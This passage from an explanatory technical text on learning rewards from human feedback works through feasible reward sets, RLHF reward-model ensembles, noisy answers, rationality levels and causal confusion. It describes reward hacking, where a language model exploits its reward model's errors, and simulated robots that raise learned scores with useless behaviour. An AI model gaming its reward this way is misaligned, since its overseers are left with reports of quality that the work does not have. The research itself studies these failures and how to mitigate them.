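In the lower half of the table, every demonstrator performed poorly, but together they covered all the portals. Maximum likelihood hardly improved, because it assigned reward to whatever the demonstrators did most often.

Kim and colleagues then trained a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to judge answers to arithmetic problems. A correct answer was a series of calls to five tools, such as "add" and "multiply". Each demonstrator could use only one tool and made dummy calls in place of the others. The researchers measured how often the trained model scored the correct answer above one that was nearly correct. With their method, it did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. Maximum likelihood averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% that a constant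 reward would achieve.

The method still picks one reward in the end, so these results do not test acting on a whole set. It picks the feasible reward under which the demonstrators, on average, outperform a poor baseline policy by the most. This excludes rewards that give the demonstrators and the baseline the same score. But it is another selection rule, and it assumes that the baseline is much worse than the demonstrators.

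### When one estimate is enough

A robot doesn't need to keep a set of rewards if they all lead to the same behaviour, as they do in the corridor. To test this for linear rewards, it only has to check the edges of the cone. Every weight vector in the cone is a mixture of the vectors along its edges, so a trajectory that is best at every edge is best everywhere in the cone. In the test room, F is best at one edge (32.5 degrees) and G is best at the other (63.4 degrees), so a single estimate could mislead the robot. If the person had also preferred D to C, F would be best at both edges, and the robot wouldn't need a selection rule.

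A single estimate also takes much less computation. The robot has to plan only once, and it can use ordinary gradient descent to train a neural network that represents the reward. With a neural network, the feasible set has no edges to check, and the robot has no simple way to find the worst case. Even with linear rewards, the number of edges can grow very quickly with the number of features. The extra work may not be worthwhile for a robot that will stay in one environment or can easily get more feedback.

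The main advantage of a set is that it can show when an estimate is unreliable. If F wins at one edge of the set and G wins at another, the robot can ask the person to compare them. At the midpoint F is ahead by 0.52, so a robot that kept only that estimate would have no reason to ask.

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) gives related evidence for policies instead of rewards. Five policies behaved identically in a task with five jobs but differently when there were six to ten. A majority vote among them did better than picking one at random. In the test room, a vote among equally likely angles would give F 77% of the votes, but a vote ignores how much the choice matters under each reward.

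The researchers also allowed every action that at least one of the five policies would take. A policy using only these actions could always finish all the jobs, but finding it required knowing what counts as success. In the test room, the same approach would allow both F and G, so the robot would still have to choose between them.

### Ensembles and sets in language-model training

Language models present the same problem on a larger scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare answers, and a neural network called a *reward model* learns from these comparisons to score answers. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. It may exploit the reward model's errors, which researchers call *reward hacking*. A common defence is an *ensemble*, a few reward models trained separately.

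Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three popular ways to combine an ensemble's scores are versions of one formula. The combined reward is

−τ log [average of exp(−r/τ)]

where τ controls how cautious the robot or language model is. If τ is very large, the formula gives the average score. As τ approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, it gives the average minus the variance divided by 2τ, which matches a third rule that penalises disagreement.

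In the test room, with all feasible angles equally likely, this formula selects F when τ is 0.2 and G when τ is 0.1. The disagreement penalty can also be too severe when the scores don't follow a bell curve. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 1 and the other two score it 0. With τ at 0.1, the full formula gives 0.16, but the penalty gives −0.09, lower than any of the ten scores. The paper clarifies what each rule assumes, but it reports no experiments to show which works best.

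An ensemble is a set of point estimates, not a feasible set. Each member may contradict some of the comparisons, and together they may miss most of the rewards that fit. Suppose the corridor robot had four reward models, with angles of 40, 45, 50 and 55 degrees. F would score highest under all four, so the robot would find no disagreement, even though rewards above 56.3 degrees also fit the feedback. The robot would also choose F if it applied the worst-case reward rule to these four models, but it chooses G when it applies the rule to the whole feasible set.

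Members of an ensemble may also share the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone cannot reveal an error common to all the reward models, because it looks exactly like a real difference in quality. They also calculate how much information an ensemble provides. If J reward models make errors of the same size with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

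J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, four models are worth only 1.6, and no number of extra models could bring the total above 2. In one of their tests with real models, four were worth about 1.5.

Afrin and Shihab then used five models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. On average, they picked a correct answer slightly more often with all five models than with one. But no other way of combining the models' scores, including taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement, was clearly better than the plain average. The answers came from a very small language model that solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test could easily have missed real differences.

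Other work goes beyond choosing among finished answers. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to a method that trains language models directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reward is implicit in how each trained model's probabilities differ from those of the original model. The paper trains an ensemble and adjusts each model's implicit rewards by subtracting its average reward for the same prompt, computed over answers it did not see in training. This gives all the models a common zero, which the worst-case rule requires. The paper then takes the lowest adjusted reward for each answer.

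Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, come closer to keeping a whole set of rewards. They consider every reward that has a given correlation with a proxy reward under the behaviour of a reference policy, and look for the policy with the highest worst-case reward over that set. They derive a formula for the worst reward, so they do not have to sample from the set. They also set the reference policy's average reward to zero, which gives the worst case a fixed reference point.

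In a language-model test, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. An ensemble achieved only slightly higher true reward than the reference policy, and lower worst-case reward than their method. The lower worst-case reward is less surprising than the small improvement in true reward, because they measured the worst case over the set that their method was designed for.

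Their set is a real set of rewards, but it does not come from feedback inequalities, so it can include a reward that contradicts a person's comparison and exclude one that fits every comparison. Its size depends on a correlation that no one knows in practice, which they set to 0.4 in this test after trying several values. Kim and colleagues do start from inequalities about the demonstrators, but for their language model they turned these into penalties and trained a single network. The result is again a point estimate, and it can violate some of the inequalities if doing so improves its overall score.

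## When the true reward has been ruled out

A feasible set can be too large, so that some of its rewards lead to bad behaviour in a new environment. More feedback, or feedback from better-chosen environments, can fix that. The set can also exclude the true reward, because a person answered wrongly, the robot was mistaken about the options the person had, or no reward the robot considers matches what the person wants. Further feedback then shrinks the set without bringing the true reward back.

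### One wrong answer

Suppose the corridor robot starts with the range from 0 to 90 degrees and asks the person to compare B with C. The person prefers B but picks C by mistake. The robot keeps only the range from 63.4 to 90 degrees, which excludes the true angle of 45 degrees. It will choose C in the corridor and G in the test room, with a regret of 0.71 each time.

Nothing about this set looks wrong. It is 26.6 degrees wide, narrower than the range left by a full demonstration of B, and in each room the same behavior is best under every reward in the set.

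If the person later compares F with G and correctly prefers F, t must be at most 56.3 degrees. No angle is both above 63.4 and below 56.3, so the feasible set is empty. This reveals an error but not its source, because each answer is consistent by itself and either could be the false one.

The robot is unlikely to ask about F and G on its own, because every remaining reward ranks G higher and the answer seems certain. A robot that could invent its own options would ask about trade-offs inside the range. Its first question would cut the range at 76.7 degrees, and a correct answer would leave 63.4 to 76.7. After three correct answers the range would be only 3.3 degrees wide, and further answers would keep narrowing it towards 63.4 degrees, the edge nearest the true reward. The only clue that the true reward had been ruled out would be that every answer moved the range towards the same edge.

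### Letting the answers vote

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, look for a way to keep the true reward when some answers are false. Their robot collects comparisons in batches and cuts the feasible set, which they call the hypothesis space, once per batch. In the strict version, a reward stays in the set only if it satisfies every answer in the batch, and they prove that one false answer then removes the true reward permanently.

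In the robust version, each reward gets one vote for every answer it satisfies. The designer sets a *conservativeness level* γ, the largest share of the answers in a batch that might be false. If the batch has N answers, the robot keeps every reward with

votes ≥ (1 − γ)N

where the right-hand side is rounded down to a whole number. The true reward satisfies every correct answer, so it gets enough votes as long as the share of false answers is no more than γ. The robot never has to work out which answers are false.

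Suppose a batch contains the false answer "C over B" and the correct answers "F over G" and "B over D". With γ at one third, a reward needs two votes.

| Angle | C over B | F over G | B over D | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 32.5° | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| 32.5° to 56.3° | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 56.3° to 63.4° | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| 63.4° to 90° | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |

The strict rule would rule out every reward. The vote keeps the range from 32.5 to 56.3 degrees, which contains the true reward, but also the range from 63.4 to 90. The set is now in two pieces, which cannot happen when every reward has to satisfy every linear inequality. Xie and colleagues' robot acts on the average of rewards sampled from the set. Here the average weights would point at about 61 degrees, in the gap between the pieces, and the robot would wrongly choose G in the test room until another batch removed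 the upper piece.

Tolerating errors also makes the set shrink more slowly. If the person had correctly said "B over C", the strict rule would have left a range of 24 degrees, from 32.5 to 56.3. The vote would have left 63 degrees, from 0 to 63.4, because a reward could conflict with one answer and still remain in the set. Xie and colleagues conjecture that a higher γ generally means more questions.

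The guarantee applies to each batch separately, so γ has to cover the worst batch, not just the average one. Suppose each answer has an independent 20% chance of being false, and the robot uses batches of ten with γ at 20%. About a third of the batches would contain three or more false answers, and a single such batch removes the true reward permanently. Even with γ at 40%, the chance that ten batches in a row stay within the limit is only about 72%.

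Xie and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. A computer program compared trajectories using the true reward, and the researchers flipped a share of its answers in each batch. The rewards were neural networks, so the robot represented the feasible set by a sample of 16 networks that had passed the vote. The rival method fitted its reward with the Boltzmann formula. The table gives the average true reward over five runs, alongside the result for a robot given the true reward.

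| Task | Method | No false answers | 10% | 20% | 30% | True reward known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Voting | 137.8 | 137.0 | 130.7 | 111.3 | 148.6 |
| | Boltzmann | 143.3 | 101.4 | 52.3 | 42.8 | |
| Walking on two legs | Voting | 459.4 | 441.4 | 447.1 | 417.2 | 472.9 |
| | Boltzmann | 444.4 | 421.2 | 401.8 | 277.0 | |
| Humanoid standing up | Voting | 134.7 | 148.0 | 117.9 | 106.5 | 210.1 |
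| | Boltzmann | 107.0 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 69.3 | |

The two methods had similar scores on the first two tasks when no answers were false. When 30% of answers were false, voting lost about 20% of its score on the cart task, while the other method lost 70%.

These results depend on a good choice of γ, which the researchers set to the actual error rate. They also tried other values on the walking task, with 20% of the answers false. Performance dropped sharply with γ at zero but hardly changed with γ at 30%, so it seems safer to guess too high than too low.

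### Making a reward unlikely instead of impossible

Under hard constraints, the false answer "C over B" and the correct answer "F over G" together leave no possible reward. A robot that uses the Boltzmann formula never rules a reward out completely, so it can recover from a mistake without a voting rule. Suppose it initially considers the true angle of 45 degrees and 76.7 degrees, the middle of the wrong range, equally likely. With β at 10, the false answer makes 76.7 degrees about 1,170 times as likely as 45. The correct answer then shifts the odds the other way by a factor of about 288,000, so 45 degrees ends up about 250 times as likely as 76.7.

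One likely reason the Boltzmann method did so badly in Xie and colleagues' tests is the kind of mistake they simulated. Under the Boltzmann formula, the penalty for contradicting an answer grows with the difference in reward between the two trajectories, while the vote counts every contradicted answer equally. A false answer therefore distorts a Boltzmann estimate much more when the trajectories differ greatly in reward than when they are similar. The researchers flipped answers at random, so obvious comparisons were as likely to come out wrong as close ones. Real people probably make more of their mistakes on close comparisons, which the Boltzmann formula handles better.

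### Misjudging how reliable people are

The soft approach can also go wrong if the robot assumes the wrong β. Suppose the person's real β is 1, so they pick C over B about a third of the time, but the robot assumes β is 10. The robot should infer from this answer that 76.7 degrees is 1.9 times as likely as 45. Instead, it infers that 76.7 is 1,170 times as likely, which is nearly as bad as ruling out the true reward.

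Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, examine this error. They prove that if the person's choice falls short of the best option by an amount Δ under the true reward, then

P(choice | true reward) ≤ exp(−βΔ)

so the probability of a mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the corridor, Δ is 0.71, and with β at 10 the bound is about 0.0008.

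They recommend guessing low when β is uncertain. A low β protects the robot from overconfidence, and in their simulations a β that was too low did much less harm than one that was too high. They also argue that a low β is harmless if the person never makes mistakes, because the true reward remains a maximum likelihood estimate whatever β the robot assumes. But a low β can still bias the estimate in that case. In the corridor, when the robot saw a flawless demonstration of B, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 moved its estimate further from the true angle.

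Measuring β would be better. Ghosal and colleagues asked simulated people to give five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards, then chose the β that best explained their choices. The robot then learned an unknown reward in a grid of coloured cells. When the feedback was very noisy, the robot with the measured β had much lower regret than one with β set to 1, and did about as well as one given the true β.

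Measuring β also helped with some systematic biases, such as paying too little attention to later rewards. It didn't help when the simulated people were too optimistic about what would happen, because no single β described their choices well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the more general objection that a person would have to know the value of every option perfectly to choose with exactly the Boltzmann probabilities, and people with limited time and attention don't decide that way.

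The value of β also affects which feedback a robot should request. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative when people were reliable, but comparisons were better when people were very noisy. Someone who demonstrates almost at random will probably pick one of many options that reveal little, whereas a comparison can offer just the two options that matter. Starting with demonstrations and adding comparisons later, as Palan and colleagues did, is therefore not always best.

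In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues made demonstrations hard by giving the controls a slippery response. Measuring β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. Seven people are too few to show how much β varies in general, and the method requires people to pretend to want a reward that someone else has assigned them.

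Later work lets β vary from one answer to the next. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a language model estimates the probability D that a person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. The method then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the probability at which β falls to a half, and k controls how abruptly it falls. An answer that looks biased gets a β near zero and hardly affects the reward. The judge rates the option the person chose and not just the question, so a good answer to a misleading question keeps its full weight.

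In the main tests, the biased option was preferred in three-quarters of the training comparisons. Language models trained with the adjusted β still chose biased answers significantly less often than models trained without it. A vote could not have achieved this, because the designer would have had to set γ to at least 75%, and a reward that always favoured the biased option would have received three times as many votes as the true one.

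The method can do better because the judge adds information that the comparisons lack. But the test questions had correct answers, which a capable language model may recognise. A biased answer about how close a robot should pass would be harder to spot, because the person's own preference is the only standard.

### When a feature is missing

Even perfect answers cannot teach the robot the true reward if that reward lies outside the family it considers. Suppose the corridor robot measures speed but not clearance, so no amount of feedback can teach it to keep its distance. When the person changes A to D, the only difference the robot can detect is that D is slower. If it allows a negative weight on speed, it will infer that the person wants it to go slowly, and it will do so even in an empty corridor. If it doesn't allow a negative weight, this one correct answer empties the feasible set.

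A robot first has to notice that a feature is missing. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) treats a low β as a sign of this. The robot estimates β from the person's feedback instead of fixing it in advance, and the estimate is low when no reward built from the known features explains the feedback well. If β falls below a set threshold, the robot stops and asks the person to teach it a new feature.

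For pushes, the robot can use a simple formula, which appears in a fuller version of the work, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022):

β ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²)

Here a is the person's push, and a* is the most efficient push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, they were probably trying to change something the robot does not measure, but they may just have pushed clumsily, and the formula can't distinguish the two. An empty feasible set is ambiguous in the same way, since it could result from a missing feature or from errors in the person's feedback.

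### Teaching the missing feature

Bobu and colleagues ask people to teach a feature with *feature traces*. To teach a robot arm to avoid a laptop, a person places its hand directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The feature should be strongest at the start of the trace and weaker at each later position. For positions s₀, s₁, … , sₙ, this gives

φ(sᵢ) ≥ φ(sⱼ) whenever i comes before j

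These inequalities apply to a feature instead of a reward, and one trace gives many of them. An average trace in their reward-learning experiments had 31 positions, which makes 465 pairs. A neural network learns the feature from these pairs, using a Boltzmann formula that allows for some wobbling in the person's movement. Training also makes the feature equally strong at the start of every trace and equally weak at the end.

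The robot then adds the feature to its list and returns to the correction it couldn't explain. For the corridor robot, the change from A to D would then give the usual inequality again, but only if the robot had stored enough about both trajectories to calculate their clearance.

Bobu and colleagues taught a real seven-joint robot arm six features, including distance from a table and from a person. The person feature was stronger in front of the person than at their side. An expert needed about four traces to teach the table and laptop features well, but more for complex features, such as not passing between two objects. Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were much closer to the correct ones than an untrained network was, and not significantly worse than an expert's.

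The researchers also compared feature traces with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. When the robot lacked one feature, the rewards learned with traces were more accurate, even when novices had taught the feature. When the robot had to learn every feature from scratch, traces from an expert usually produced more accurate rewards, but traces from novices gave no reliable advantage.

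In these tests, the researchers told people which feature to teach, and most of the novices had a technical background. In practice, a person who feels uneasy about a robot may not know whether its distance, speed or height is the cause. The robot also needs sensors that record the relevant facts. If it cannot detect people, it cannot learn a feature that depends on its distance from them, however many traces it receives. In these experiments, the robot already had the position of every object.

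Ngui and colleagues showed how much this input matters. They wanted a robot to avoid a laptop when carrying an open cup but not when carrying a closed one. Bobu and colleagues' original network received positions but no information about the cup's lid, so it learned the same feature in both cases. Two networks that also received the properties of each object learned to ignore the laptop almost perfectly when the cup was closed.

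A missing feature is a different problem from a known feature that the demonstrations cover poorly. When coverage is poor, the robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) asks for more demonstrations that focus on that feature.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

One way to avoid leaving out features is to give a neural network everything the robot can measure. This makes it more likely that the network can represent the correct reward, but it also lets the network represent many wrong rewards that fit the same feedback.

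Suppose the corridor robot also records how far to the left it passes, and the person has always stood on the right. Its leftward distance then equals its clearance on every trajectory. The weights (1, 1, 0) on speed, clearance and leftward distance give the same scores as (1, 0, 1), so no feedback from this corridor can distinguish the two. If the person moves to the left side, a robot with the second set of weights will steer towards the person.

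Researchers call it *causal confusion* when the learned reward depends on something that merely accompanies the real reason for a preference. In this example the feasible set still contains the true reward, but the set is too large and the robot has picked the wrong member.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how easily this happens. In three simulated robot tasks, they generated trajectories that ranged from expert to completely random. A program compared the trajectories using the true reward, so the comparisons contained no mistakes. A neural network learned a reward from up to 52,326 of these comparisons, and a robot then learned to maximise that reward. The researchers made sure the network received all the information it needed.

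| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards predicted preferences well but often produced useless behaviour. In the feeding task, every successful trajectory approached the mouth from the front. The reward should have depended on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the network learned to reward making the signed difference as small as possible. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, where no successful trajectory had gone. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun, because the network had put a small positive weight on joint speed. That weight hardly affected the training comparisons, but the robot could raise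 its score greatly by spinning fast enough.

Removing irrelevant measurements from the input helped a great deal. In the reaching task, performance fell almost steadily as the researchers added them back. Hiding relevant information hurt performance. When the network's input left out the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it.

False answers made the confusion worse, and more answers of the same quality did not help. With noisy comparisons, training a network on more data raised its accuracy on held-out preferences from 98.5% to 99.5% but led to worse behaviour. Tien and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset without more variety contains more pairs of nearly equal trajectories, which people are more likely to rank wrongly.

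They also measured the distance between each learned reward for feeding and the true one. On the trajectories used for training, the reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect answers, at 0.136 against 0.165. On the trajectories that robots produced while maximising the learned rewards, it was farther away, at 0.164 against 0.130. Checking rewards only on the kind of data used to train them can therefore make the worse one look better.

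Good behaviour during learning is not a reliable check either. Many systems train the agent and its reward together, so the reward only has to guide that agent through its own learning. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the finished reward and used it to train new agents from scratch. In a simulated running task, they gave the original agent more practice between rounds of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons the same. The original agent ran better but the new agents ran worse, because the extra practice had filled the comparisons with good runs and left the reward a poor guide for beginners. In a small grid, averaging five separately trained rewards prevented such failures, because the average was less likely to give a very high score to a place missing from the data.

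### Adding the reason for a preference

If a comparison fits several explanations, a person can say which is correct. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up the larger of two boxes. In every training comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, so the robot may learn to prefer red. A person can remove the ambiguity by saying "I prefer this one because it picks up the large box."

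Their method splits each trajectory's score into a part that matches the stated reason and a remainder. In one version, the training encourages the difference in the first part to be larger than the difference in the remainder. For the corridor robot that also measures leftward distance, suppose the person prefers B to A "because it stays further from me". B has 2 more clearance, 2 more leftward distance and 1 less speed. Treated as a hard constraint, the reason means

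2w₂ ≥ 2w₃ − w₁

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights on speed, clearance and leftward distance. The true weights (1, 1, 0) satisfy this, since 2 is more than −1. The confused weights (1, 0, 1) do not, since 0 is less than 1. The reason therefore separates two rewards that no comparison in this corridor could.

A stricter version requires the remainders to be equal. That would be a mistake here because the person gave up some speed for the extra clearance, and the robot would have to assume that the lost speed didn't matter or that something else offset it. Hwang and colleagues recommend the strict version only when the remainders vary little. The looser version can also fail. Its inequality is false if someone prefers a trajectory that is both faster and further away but mentions only the distance, even though speed mattered more to them.

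In tests that swapped the colours after training, the learned rewards predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as those from other methods. In new tasks where the same reasons applied, robots trained on the rewards performed up to twice as well.

Reward models for language models have similar problems with features such as the length or style of an answer. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes separating the factors that should affect the reward from those that should not, and calculating the reward from only the first group. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) changes the training data. A language model lists the qualities that matter in an answer, and the method creates pairs of answers that differ in only one of them. It also creates pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways and labels them as ties, which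 amounts to requiring r(ξ₁) = r(ξ₂). The method improved average accuracy on a standard test of reward models by up to 5.4%. But if the language model leaves out a quality that people care about, a pair that differs in that quality can be wrongly labeled a tie, which excludes the true reward.
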